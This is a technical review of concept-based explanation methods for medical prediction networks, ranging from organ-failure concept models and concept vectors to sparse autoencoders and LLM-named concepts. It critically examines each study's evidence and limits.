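The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) grades six systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure): the lungs, the heart and circulation, the liver, blood clotting, the kidneys and the nervous system. Kumar, Kannampallil and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Longitudinal Clinical Outcomes Using Domain-Knowledge Driven Intermediate Concepts*, use these grades as concepts. Their network estimates, at each hour of an intensive care stay, the risk that the patient will die within 24 hours. Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2021) had introduced the design in *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction*. It works in five steps:

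1. One module fills the gaps in 87 laboratory values and vital signs, using the measurements before and after each gap.
2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from hour to hour, turns the series into a point in latent space. The model then adds 24 fixed facts, such as age and existing illnesses.
3. A concept branch predicts the worst score that each organ system will reach in the next 24 hours, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
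4. A separate relevance branch gives each system a weight between 0 and 1.
5. The model multiplies each score by its weight, adds the six products and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function.

Suppose the network predicts a lung score of 0.75 and a kidney score of 0.50, gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.4, and predicts no failure elsewhere. The weighted sum is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80, which gives a probability of 0.69. The lung term is three-quarters of the sum, so a doctor would read predicted lung failure as the main reason.

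Neither scores nor weights can be negative in the published formula, so the lowest possible sum is 0. A patient with no expected organ failure has that sum, which gives a 50% risk of dying within a day. This is oddly high, so the working model presumably includes a constant that the formula leaves out.

Training minimises three errors at once:

loss = 1 × mortality loss + 10 × concept loss + 0.001 × imputation loss

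The mortality loss is −ln p for a patient who dies and −ln(1 − p) for one who survives, where p is the predicted probability of death. The concept loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual organ scores. The imputation loss compares the filled-in values with real measurements where these exist. Frequently measured variables dominate the imputation loss, so Kumar and colleagues gave it a tiny weight to keep it from outweighing the other two.

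Kumar and colleagues used 22,944 intensive care admissions to a Boston hospital, 8.9% of which ended in death, and compared their model with a plain network that had the same recurrent layers but no concepts. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.92 and 0.91, but the graph in the 2021 paper gives the higher score to one network and the text gives it to the other. When deaths are rare, the area under the precision-recall curve is more informative, because it depends on how many of the flagged patients die. The graph gives 0.406 for the plain network and 0.348 for the concept network, while the text gives 0.224 and 0.227. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the concepts do not reduce performance, but if the graph is right, the concept network's precision-recall score was about a seventh lower than the plain network's.

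The explanation can change as a patient's condition does. For one patient, who died 80 hours after admission, the liver had the highest weight in the explanation for the first 20 hours, followed by the kidneys. As the predicted risk rose, the weights for the lungs and nervous system increased too. But the organ scores are forecasts, so a doctor has to wait a day to find out whether they were right. A score can also point to the wrong organ. Kumar and colleagues note that bilirubin, the blood test behind the liver score, also rises with gallbladder disease or when red blood cells break down.

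The weights are harder to trust than the organ scores because the relevance branch computes them from everything the network has encoded about the patient. Two patients with identical scores could therefore receive different risks because one has cancer, and the difference would appear in the explanation as greater relevance of, say, the lungs.

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues checked the weights by dropping one concept at a time and comparing the fall in predicted probability with the concept's weight. The two were correlated, which they took as evidence that the weights reflect true importance. But dropping a concept removes its weight times its score from the sum, so the formula itself produces much of that correlation. The test cannot detect information that reaches the prediction through the weights.

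### What joint training gains and costs

Like a concept bottleneck model, this model learns its concepts and its prediction together, so it cannot explain a network that is already in use. The advantage is that training makes the network encode the organ scores, and the model calculates its prediction from them. Kumar and colleagues also argue that when a post-hoc explanation looks wrong, it is difficult to tell whether the network or the explanation method is at fault.

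As with attribute regularisation, every training patient needs labels, and adding a concept requires retraining the model. Hourly labels are easy to get for SOFA, but they would take a lot of work for a concept that requires a doctor's judgement. The concept branch is also trained on the mortality error, so its "kidney score" can drift towards whatever predicts death. The weight of 10 on the concept loss limits this drift but doesn't rule it out.

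The 2021 experiments don't show how much joint training improved the concepts, because they compared only the predictions of death. The obvious test would be to fit a separate proposer to the plain network's latent space and measure how well it predicts the same six scores.

### Concept vectors that follow a patient over time

Mincu and colleagues left their network unchanged. They trained it to predict kidney injury within the next 48 hours, using the records of adults in intensive care from a collection of 47,296 patients. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.80.

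Here the examples of a concept are stretches of time instead of images. For kidney injury, Mincu and colleagues chose patients whose kidneys were working normally at first but who later reached the second of three stages of injury. They matched these patients with others who had no injury but were similar in age, sex, length of stay and survival. A linear classifier separated the two groups' activations and supplied the concept vector. Classifiers fitted to all of the last 24 hours worked best when applied to other times. Those fitted only to the final hour, or to the difference between the first and last hours, seemed to overfit.

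To see whether a concept is emerging in a patient, they compare the vector v with the patient's movement through latent space over the past day:

alignment = v · (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₂₄) ÷ ‖Φₜ − Φₜ₋₂₄‖

Φₜ is the activation at hour t. The alignment is 1 if the point has moved straight along the vector, 0 if it has moved at right angles and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. In the invented heart network, the vector (−0.8, −0.6) points towards stronger pumping. If a patient's point moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1) in a day, the alignment is −0.8, so the pumping has weakened. The concept may still have no effect on the prediction, so Mincu and colleagues also calculate the prediction's sensitivity to the concept at each hour.

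They first tried the approach on artificial series in which each of two concepts affected only one of two outcomes. The alignment rose sharply when a concept appeared, and only the relevant concept had sensitivities clearly different from zero. Results on real records were less clear.

| Concept | Could a classifier read it? | Effect on predicted kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Yes, with high accuracy | Positive in every case |
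| Anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs) | Yes, but less accurately | Small and inconsistent |
| Antibiotics | Yes, with 61 to 65% accuracy | Present |
| Sex | Not significantly better than chance | Not reported |

The kidney injury concept is only a sanity check, because it is nearly the same as the outcome the network predicts. The painkillers are a better test, since they are known to harm the kidneys. Mincu and colleagues compared patients who took them before a kidney injury with patients who had a kidney injury without taking them. The weak result could mean that the network makes little use of information about the drugs or that the vector represents them badly.

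The antibiotics concept was meant to represent bacterial infection, which can lead to sepsis and then to kidney injury. But some antibiotics, such as vancomycin, can also damage the kidneys. A doctor who reads that "antibiotics" affected the risk can't tell whether the network responded to the infection or to the drug, and the two require different treatment.

The network was not given sex as an input, and the classifier could not recover it from the activations. Mincu and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network ignores sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window badly chosen. They also warn that an analyst might keep adjusting a concept's definition until it gives a significant result. One clinician assessed the concepts and results, but nobody tested whether they would help with treatment.

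### Heart measures inferred from an electrocardiogram

Most patient records lack cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute, because measuring it usually requires an invasive procedure. In *Learning to Predict with Supporting Evidence*, Raghu, Guttag and colleagues (2021) trained a network to infer it from an electrocardiogram and eight other facts, including blood pressure, heart rate and age. The network also infers the resistance of the blood vessels, the elasticity of the arteries and the durations of the heart's contraction and filling. Its main task is to predict death within six months. The data came from 3,728 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, 9.7% of whom died in that period.

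The network doesn't need a label for each patient because it learns from an equation:

C · dP/dt + P/R = I(t)

P is the blood pressure, I(t) is the flow from the heart, C is the elasticity of the arteries and R is the resistance. The equation treats the arteries as an elastic bag with a narrow outlet, so some of the blood stretches the bag and the rest leaves. The network estimates the five hidden quantities, the equation computes the blood pressure they would produce, and training penalises any difference from the measured pressure. The heart rate provides another check. If contraction takes 0.3 seconds and filling takes 0.6, the heart must beat 60/0.9 ≈ 67 times a minute.

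The area under the ROC curve for predicting death was 0.74, against 0.75 for a network without the hidden quantities. The inferred values reproduced the patients' blood pressure with an R² of 0.90 and their heart rate with an R² of 0.83. Individual values could still be wrong, because the network infers five quantities and the equations relate them to only three measurements. For example, average pressure depends roughly on cardiac output times resistance, so halving one and doubling the other changes it little.

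Only cardiac output had enough real measurements for a direct check. The network separated patients above and below 4 litres a minute, the lower limit of normal, with an F1 score of 0.78.

Patients with high predicted risk had lower estimated cardiac output and higher estimated resistance, as a cardiologist would expect. Raghu and colleagues present this as a sign that the evidence is consistent with medical knowledge, but their training method partly produces this pattern. It pulls the estimates towards values typical of patients who died when predicted risk is high, and towards values typical of survivors when it is low. If the network overestimates a patient's risk, it may therefore also underestimate their cardiac output, which would make the mistake more convincing. Raghu and colleagues call the estimates "supporting evidence" rather than an explanation because the estimates may not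 have caused the prediction.

Raghu and colleagues compared this evidence with a ranking of inputs for a high-risk patient. The ranking emphasised a heart rate of 80, which is normal and gives a doctor nothing to act on. The inferred quantities were low cardiac output and high resistance, which doctors can treat. They did not test the evidence with clinicians, and they call for extensive user studies before any hospital uses it.

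The method explains little about the electrocardiogram itself. During training, a mismatch in the trace counts 2,500 times less than an equally large mismatch in blood pressure or heart rate, and the model reconstructs only the start of one of the twelve traces. Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiment on abnormal heartbeats is more direct evidence that a concept proposer can detect what cardiologists see in a trace, but its concepts were types of beat, not measures such as the duration of an interval.

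### Letting clinicians define the concepts

*Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) presents CLEF, a method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, not a latent space. The paper applies it to a random forest that uses 43 facts about a patient to predict their risk of death. The data came from 34,212 people who took a treadmill test at Detroit-area hospitals. Of these, 11.5% died within ten years.

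In CLEF, clinicians label features rather than patients. A clinician first names one feature for each concept, such as insulin use for diabetes. The program then proposes seven more features per concept, and the clinician accepts or rejects each one. The program favours features that would help reproduce the forest's predictions and tend to occur in the same patients as features already accepted. A patient has a concept if any of its features is present.

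To explain the prediction for one patient, the program draws 1,000 patients and gives more weight to those who resemble that patient. It then fits a small decision tree or a logistic regression that reproduces the forest's predictions from the concepts.

CLEF also produces a counterfactual, the smallest change in the concepts that would reverse the prediction. With a tree, the program picks the path to the opposite prediction that has the fewest conditions the patient fails to meet. With a logistic regression, it switches one concept at a time and keeps the switch that makes the opposite prediction most probable. In one example, a patient was at high risk because of hypertension, obesity and dyslipidaemia (abnormal blood fats), and would have been at low risk without the dyslipidaemia.

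A counterfactual about a concept is only useful if the patient could change the features behind it, and that may be impossible. A body mass index over 30 is on the feature lists for both obesity and dyslipidaemia, so anyone above that threshold has both concepts, whatever their blood fat levels. Taking a statin also counts as dyslipidaemia, so a patient whose treatment works still has the concept.

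The feedback in the experiments was simulated. Al-Mallah, who works at a heart centre in Houston, listed the correct features for five concepts in advance, and the program accepted a proposed feature if it was on the list. Real clinicians might disagree with one another or accept a plausible feature that doesn't belong to the concept.

The trees gave the same prediction as the forest for 88% of patients. A logistic regression on the original features matched the forest for 67%, and a version in which the simulated clinician labelled patients instead of features matched it for 77%. The 88% is hard to judge without knowing what share of patients the forest classified as high risk. CLEF also identified the concepts with 98% accuracy, but the answers came from the same list as the feedback.

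### Do rankings of inputs beat chance?

Rankings of inputs remain the main alternative to concepts for patient records. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six ranking methods on networks that predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They trained three networks for each task and applied the methods to about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

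They removed the inputs that a method ranked as important and measured how far the predicted probability fell. They then did the same with the inputs ranked as unimportant, and combined the results:

score = fall without the important inputs × (1 − fall without the unimportant inputs)

If removing the important inputs lowers a probability from 0.80 to 0.30 and removing the others lowers it to 0.75, the score is 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475. The table gives the number of combinations in which each method scored higher than a random ranking and than Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

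| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer (attention weights combined with gradients) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME, which like CLEF fits a simple model around one patient, did no better than chance in a third of the combinations. SHAP always beat chance, but Fan and colleagues advise against it because they estimate that explaining the predictions of death for all 137,778 patients would take 300 hours. That is about eight seconds per patient, which might be acceptable for a doctor with one patient but is too slow for auditing a whole hospital.

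Chefer's method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, but it works only on networks with attention layers, which learn how much weight to give each part of the input. Fan and colleagues write that adding these layers to a recurrent network does not harm its predictions. Most of their results support this, but for ketoacidosis the F1 score fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

The benchmark included no concept-based methods, so it is unknown whether organ scores or concept vectors would have beaten a random choice of concepts on the same patients.

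## What if nobody has labelled the clinical concepts?

A program can calculate organ-failure scores from a patient's record, but someone who knows what an ulcer looks like must first pick out the frames of a bowel video that show one. *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging* (Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed, 2023) describes this problem in capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. There are many images but few annotations, only a medical expert can add more, and each new concept needs its own examples and classifier.

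A list of concepts drawn up in advance also limits what an explanation can reveal. In the AIhub interview *Exploring layers in deep learning models* (2023), Mara Graziani argues that people ask about concepts that fit what they already know and so overlook others that might matter. She adds that in fields such as biology, it may not be clear what the concepts are.

Without labels, an algorithm can first propose candidate concepts from the latent space, and an expert or another model can then decide what each one represents. The expert might look at a few hundred candidates instead of labelling thousands of images.

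### Splitting the latent space into its main directions

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, start by running the whole training set through the network. They put one layer's activations into a table Φ, with a row for each image and a column for each number. Singular value decomposition then rewrites the table as a product of three others:

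Φ = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the singular vectors, which form a new set of perpendicular axes for the latent space. Σ contains a singular value for each axis, which measures how far the activations extend along it. U contains each image's rescaled position along each axis.

Activations can vary a lot in a direction that hardly affects the prediction. The second step therefore calculates the output's sensitivity to each singular vector and ranks the vectors for each class. Suppose the patients in the invented heart network vary most along (−0.6, 0.8) and less along (0.8, 0.6). The gradient of the disease score is (1, 0.5), so the sensitivities are −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 and 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the direction with less variation ranks first. This direction is exactly opposite to the ejection fraction vector, so a step along it means weaker pumping. A researcher couldn't tell that from the calculation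 and would have to compare the hearts at both ends of the direction.

The third step is necessary because concepts, unlike singular vectors, need not be at right angles to each other. The directions for weak pumping and an enlarged chamber, for example, may be close. A layer can also represent more concepts than it has numbers, but it cannot have more singular vectors than numbers. The team therefore re-expresses the activations along the singular vectors and groups them with k-means clustering, which places each point in the group with the nearest average. The vector to the centre of each group becomes a candidate concept.

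In the published examples, the method was applied to a standard classifier of everyday photographs, where it found the stripes of zebras, the tyres of police vans and the glossy reflections on bubbles. Anyone can recognise a stripe, but a specialist might need some time to identify a candidate concept from a pathology slide. Graziani leaves health care to future work, so these results don't show how well the method would find clinical concepts.

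### Asking a gastroenterologist to name the candidates

Vats and colleagues applied a similar idea to capsule endoscopy. Their concept mapping module works in five steps:

1. They train an image generator, StyleGAN2, on 200,000 unlabelled capsule images. The generator draws an image from a point with 512 coordinates.
2. They split this latent space into 512 candidate directions.
3. A gastroenterologist with 28 years of experience looks at images for the candidates and helps to name them.
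4. The researchers keep the five that could explain an abnormal image: mild inflammation, severe inflammation, changes in the blood vessels, ulcers and polyps. They leave out anatomy, debris, intestinal fluid and the type of camera.
5. They train an encoder to place any image in the generator's latent space. When the diagnostic network calls an image abnormal, the module reports the concept whose direction is closest to the image's point.

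The encoder's loss has three terms:

loss = 0.6 × contrastive loss + 0.2 × squared error + 0.2 × KL divergence

The contrastive loss is low when images of the same concept point in the same direction and images of different concepts point at right angles. The squared error measures how far the encoder puts an image from its correct point, and the KL divergence compares the overall spread of the points with the correct one. Because the contrastive loss assumes that each image shows a single concept, the module would report only inflammation or only an ulcer in a bowel that has both.

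Vats and colleagues show example images but don't report how often the module retrieves the right concept. They note that it cannot explain images unlike the generator's training images. More fundamentally, the encoder receives the image, not the diagnostic network's activations, so it can't detect that a network has mistaken debris for a lesion. The module couldn't report that mistake anyway, because the researchers removed debris from its list.

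### Sampling many sets of concepts

The method by Brown and colleagues lets an expert choose among several sets of concepts. It generates many small bottleneck models as candidates, instead of starting from a finished network. To generate them, it uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples settings of the weights more often the better they fit the data. The method then discards the inaccurate models.

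Many of the remaining models are nearly identical, so the program selects a varied subset. It starts with one at random and repeatedly adds

the candidate c with the largest value of: min D(c, p) over all p already selected

D is the distance between two candidates, for example the number of patients for whom their concepts disagree. The rule adds whichever candidate is farthest from its closest match in the subset. On artificial data with seven valid sets of concepts, 20 proposals chosen this way included up to six of them, while 20 chosen by k-means clustering included only one.

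Brown and colleagues then used five vital signs from intensive care records, measured at 2,252 time points. For each vital sign, they defined a concept for whether it had crossed a dangerous threshold, and they labelled a patient as needing urgent attention if at least two vital signs had. The program did not receive the concepts. Its 20 proposals matched four of the five (an F1 score of at least 0.9) but missed the one for blood pressure. When the researchers supplied the breathing-rate concept and asked for others to go with it, the program found only one or two of the remaining four.

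Brown and colleagues also report that the program found the complete correct set within its first three proposals, which is hard to reconcile with its failure to find blood pressure. The task was easier than a real one. Each concept depended on a single input, whereas a concept such as "sepsis" depends on many. The outcome depended only on the concepts, and a program did the matching instead of an expert.

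### Sparse autoencoders

Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders. A layer with 500 numbers may represent thousands of concepts, because any one patient has only a few of them. Each number then responds to several unrelated findings, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rebuilds activations instead of images, and its middle layer usually has more units than the activation has numbers, but only a few of these units should be active at once:

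z = ReLU(W₁ · Φ(x) + b₁)

rebuilt activation = W₂ · z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so z is a long list made up mostly of zeros. Each unit has its own column in W₂, which is a direction in latent space and can serve as a concept vector. Training minimises

loss = ‖Φ(x) − rebuilt activation‖² + λ × sum of the values in z

The second term keeps most units at zero. For example, if we ignore the constants b₁ and b₂, two units that point along the axes can exactly rebuild the activation of the patient at (2, 1) in the invented heart network. They need values of 2 and 1, which gives a penalty of 3λ. A single unit of length one that points at the patient can also rebuild the activation exactly, with a value of √5 ≈ 2.24 and a penalty of 2.24λ, so the loss is lower with the single unit. If many patients lie in that direction, training will tend to give it its own unit.

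In *MedConcept*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Merlin, a foundation model for abdominal CT scans. As a vision-language model, Merlin learned from scans paired with text and places both in a shared latent space. To name the autoencoders' units, the researchers took terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary, and had ChatGPT add synonyms. They used Merlin's text encoder to turn each term into a vector, then gave each unit the term whose vector was closest in direction to the unit's own. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) had introduced this naming method for CLIP, a general vision-language model.

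To check the names, Haque and colleagues gave a separate medical language model, MedGemma, the radiologist's report for each scan. For each of the scan's 25 most active concepts, MedGemma judged whether the report supported it, failed to support it or was unclear. In a collection of 25,494 scans, the report typically supported 30 to 35% of the names. In another collection of 9,262 scans, the report supported fewer than 10% and failed to support more than 80%.

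Haque and colleagues say the figures are low partly because radiologists often leave normal or minor findings out of their reports. But the higher figure may overstate how well the method works, because terms for the liver and its vessels fit many abdominal reports, and the study gives no score for randomly chosen terms. The method also gives every unit the nearest term, even when no term is close.

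### Sparse autoencoders for health records

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find faults in networks that read hospital discharge notes. The networks predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of discharge, as happened after 1,830 of 49,832 stays. Such a network can respond to templates, separators and standard phrases that carry no information about the patient's health.

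The autoencoders had 8,192 or more units, of which 64 could be active for each word or word fragment. For each unit, Google's Gemini model read the ten passages that activated it most, described the unit's concept, and judged whether the concept was related to death or was an artefact of the note's format. If the concept was a diagnosis, Gemini also chose a code from a list retrieved from the International Classification of Diseases, to prevent made-up codes. Mu and Chen then trained the networks further while subtracting the contributions of the artefact units.

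In one configuration, this subtraction raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.832 to 0.858. However, deleting the visible artefacts from the notes gave 0.855, and in another configuration the subtraction lowered the area slightly, from 0.856 to 0.852. Mu and Chen got better evidence for the labels by blocking equal numbers of artefact units and units related to death. Blocking the artefact units improved the predictions and blocking the units related to death made them worse, so the labels must be right often enough to separate the two groups, though individual labels could still be wrong.

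*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) names units by their effect on the output. The paper's network, ExtraCare, predicts future diagnoses from the codes in a patient's earlier visits, and its sparse autoencoder is trained along with the rest of the network. The researchers set one unit to zero and record which diagnoses' predicted probabilities change by more than five percentage points. Setting unit 237 to zero, for example, mainly changed the predictions for generalised anxiety disorder and depression.

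This kind of name is based on the network's behaviour, but a doctor can't tell from it what the unit detects. The anxiety unit might respond to earlier anxiety, to insomnia or to a mixture of codes common at certain clinics. ExtraCare predicted well in unfamiliar hospitals. After training on data from the north-eastern and southern United States, it predicted heart failure in the West and Midwest with an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for a network that didn't adjust for the new region.

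### Letting a language model label the images

A research team at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan uses a language model both to name the concepts and to label images with them. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, convert a trained image classifier into a concept bottleneck in four steps:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations and remove units that are almost never active.
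2. GPT-4.1 sees ten images that strongly activate a unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the inactive images closely resemble the active ones. GPT-4.1 writes a short name, and a program merges names that mean almost the same thing.
3. GPT-4.1 labels each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, 25 at a time.
4. The researchers train a new layer to predict these labels from the classifier's activations, then a weighted sum to predict the diagnosis from the concepts.

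They could have skipped the last two steps and used the autoencoder's units directly, but chose not to because they regard a concept's name as only a hypothesis about what the unit responds to. The new layer learns from images that GPT-4.1 has labelled with the name, so it should fit the name better than the original unit did. But this also makes the concept less directly tied to the network it came from. The result is a new classifier, like the post-hoc bottlenecks described earlier, and it doesn't explain the old one.

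Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, so the 73 concepts for skin lesions cost less than $12. The table compares bottlenecks that sort skin lesions into seven types and use about five concepts on average to explain at least 95% of each decision.

| Source of the concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, no concepts | 79.4% |
| Units found in the network, named and labelled by GPT-4.1 | 72.8% |
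| List written by a language model, labelled by an object detector | 64.6% |
| List written by a language model, matched to images with CLIP | 61.4% |
| General concepts found in CLIP (*Discover-then-Name*) | 35.4% to 43.9% |

Concepts from the network's own latent space clearly work better here than lists written without looking at it. For skin lesions, the language models' lists included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. The new bottleneck was still nearly seven points less accurate than the original network, a gap De Santis acknowledges in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*.

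### ConceptCLIP and CLEAR

A vision-language model trained on medical images can label concepts without a sparse autoencoder. *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (Nie, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, ConceptCLIP, trained on 23 million images and captions from scientific articles. A program found the medical terms in each caption and linked them to the Unified Medical Language System, so that synonyms counted as one concept. Training then matched whole images with whole captions, and paired each concept with the image region that matched it best, so nobody had to mark the regions.

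To label a new image, ConceptCLIP compares it with a short text for each possible answer and chooses the most similar. According to SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026), an account of the version published in Nature Biomedical Engineering, ConceptCLIP was tested on 5,901 images and 53 concepts. It did about 10% better than two earlier models, PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP. A bottleneck built on ConceptCLIP had an area under the ROC curve about six points higher than the next best.

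ConceptCLIP could save a researcher much of the labelling needed for a concept vector. It would label the images, and the researcher would then fit the vector in the latent space of whichever network needs explaining. But errors in the labels would carry over into the vector, and SmartX Lab warns that the region matching may sometimes pick out artefacts or noise. ConceptCLIP also needs a list of concepts to choose from, so the bias in deciding what to look for remains.

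*CLEAR* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of concepts from radiologists' reports. The team trained a vision-language model on 873,342 chest X-rays and their reports, then used a language model to split the reports into 368,294 short observations, such as "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart). CLEAR measures how similar an X-ray is to each observation. A text model turns the observations into vectors so that similar observations count together. A weighted sum gives the diagnosis, so a radiologist can list the observations that contributed most.

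The list exposed a fault in how CLEAR recognised widening of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. The top observations were nearly all about partly collapsed lungs, which often accompanied the label in the training data. Han and colleagues kept only the 49,167 observations about the mediastinum and refitted the weighted sum. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* reports that the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.727 to 0.784. An older model, CheXzero, had reached 0.896 on the same finding without training on labelled examples, so the correction recovered only part of the performance that such training can lose.

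### Does the name fit the direction?

The main objection to automatic naming is that a language model will write a fluent name for almost any set of images. De Santis and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 had given some concepts for ordinary moles names about skin tone. The units had responded to the skin around the mole, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted slight distortions caused by the highlighting. A dermatologist who saw only the name might conclude that the network used the patient's skin colour.

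A bottleneck model can predict well even when its concepts have the wrong names. De Santis and colleagues also trained bottlenecks for bird photographs with random words in place of concepts. When each prediction could draw on ten or more concepts, the random words gave about the same accuracy as the real ones. The concept layer can pass on useful information whatever its outputs are called, a problem known as leakage. The real names did better when each prediction used only three to five concepts.

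Researchers can test concept names on images that played no part in the naming. De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label test images of skin lesions and compared its labels with the concept layer's predictions. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.81, but only 0.67 for the worst tenth of concepts. GPT-4.1 had also labelled the training images, and whenever it labelled an image, it was shown the concept's name and the 25 images that most activated the concept's unit. The result shows that the concepts are learnable and consistent, but a dermatologist might label the same images differently.

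A stricter test would give a dermatologist only the name and 100 new images, 50 of which activate the unit, and ask which images the name fits. If it fits 45 of the active images and 5 of the others, it describes the unit well. If it fits 40 of the others as well as the 45, it is too broad, as "brown lesion" might be.

Experts have judged some of the concept names, but usually from the text without the images. Three radiologists rated CLEAR's ten most important observations for each of 13 findings. They considered 89.8% relevant to the diagnosis and the rest medically valid but not specific, and they classified none as artefacts. For widened mediastinum, only 20% were relevant, which confirms the fault that Han and colleagues had found. But the radiologists did not check whether each observation was visible on the X-rays that scored highly for it. The observations come from reports, which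 are unlikely to mention a scanner mark, so the absence of artefacts among them is weak evidence that the model ignores artefacts. A reviewer objected that CLEAR finds text that correlates with its latent features without verifying that the findings are real. Han and colleagues agreed and stopped describing predictions as "traceable" to observations.

Hu and colleagues asked two people with medical training to compare ExtraCare's explanations with those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The raters preferred ExtraCare's in 64% of judgements, but chance could easily produce such a majority with only 25 patients.

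Naming each unit several times shows whether its label is stable. Mu and Chen ran Gemini three times on each unit and treated a unit as an artefact only if all three runs agreed. The runs were unanimous on whether a unit was an artefact for 88 to 93% of units, and on whether it was related to death for 83 to 88%. However, the same model can repeat a mistake, and no clinician checked the labels. A more convincing result is that three separately trained autoencoders all contained units for walking or mobility, and these were among the strongest signs of survival in each. This could be a mistake only if both the autoencoder and the naming went wrong in the same way each time.

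### Clinical measures or patterns that resemble them?

Most of the concepts in these studies are not yet clinical measures. Ejection fraction is a percentage with a definition that doesn't depend on any network, so two hospitals can compare their values. An autoencoder unit named "enlarged heart" has only an activation. An activation of 2.4 doesn't correspond to any number of centimetres, and it could change if someone retrained the autoencoder. Brown and colleagues came closest to recovering measures, since their concepts were thresholds on vital signs, but they had built the outcome from those thresholds.

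A researcher could turn a candidate direction into a measure by measuring the quantity in some patients and fitting a straight line that relates it to their positions along the direction. This would still need labels, but far fewer than fitting a concept vector from scratch. The line has only two numbers to estimate, while a concept vector has 64 or more weights, so a few dozen labelled patients might be enough.

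Trying many candidate directions brings back the risk of overfitting. If a researcher compared 512 unrelated directions with the ejection fractions of 20 patients, the best would typically reach an R² of about 0.4 by chance. The chosen direction would therefore need to be tested on new patients.

Some directions may affect the prediction without matching anything a clinician recognises. They could reflect a fault in the data or a sign of disease that nobody has described, and Graziani hopes that methods like hers will uncover such signs. A program that always assigns the nearest medical term would hide both possibilities. It would be safer to name a direction only if it meets a minimum similarity to a medical term, and leave the others unnamed until someone has looked at the patients.

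## Does the network actually use the measures that can be read from it?

A network can hold a clinical measure in its latent space without using it for the prediction. Suppose a researcher finds that the invented heart network also contains the resting heart rate:

heart rate = 70 + 5·z1 − 10·z2

Suppose too that this formula is exactly right for every patient, so R² is 1. The patient at (2, 1) has a heart rate of 70 + 10 − 10 = 70 beats a minute. The weights (5, −10) have a length of about 11.2, so the unit concept vector is (0.447, −0.894). The gradient of the disease score is (1, 0.5), so the sensitivity is 0.447 − 0.894 × 0.5 = 0. A step of length one along the concept vector moves the patient to (2.45, 0.11) and raises the heart rate to 81, but the disease score stays at 1.0. An explanation that listed heart rate among the reasons for the prediction would therefore be wrong about the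 network, even if it gave the patient's heart rate correctly.

Real networks hold a lot of information that nobody trained them to predict. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examined networks that detect disease in chest X-rays and in images of the eye and skin. The researchers froze all but the output layer and retrained that layer to predict the patient's age, race and sex. The frozen layers contained significant information about all three. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, write that it remains unclear how to establish whether a network uses such information. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking whether networks that encode an attribute more strongly also treat patient groups less fairly. This comparison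 requires several networks, but a hospital usually has only one to explain.

### Concepts that share a direction

A network can appear sensitive to a concept it ignores if the concept's vector is similar to that of a concept it uses. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated when the colours were random, slightly similar when only triangles could be red, and almost identical when the two always occurred together.

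One of the network's tasks was to spot striped triangles of any colour. When the colours were random, only the vectors for stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores. When only triangles could be red, the vector for "red" had a high score too. The network still recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use the colour. But red could have raised the network's output without changing any decision.

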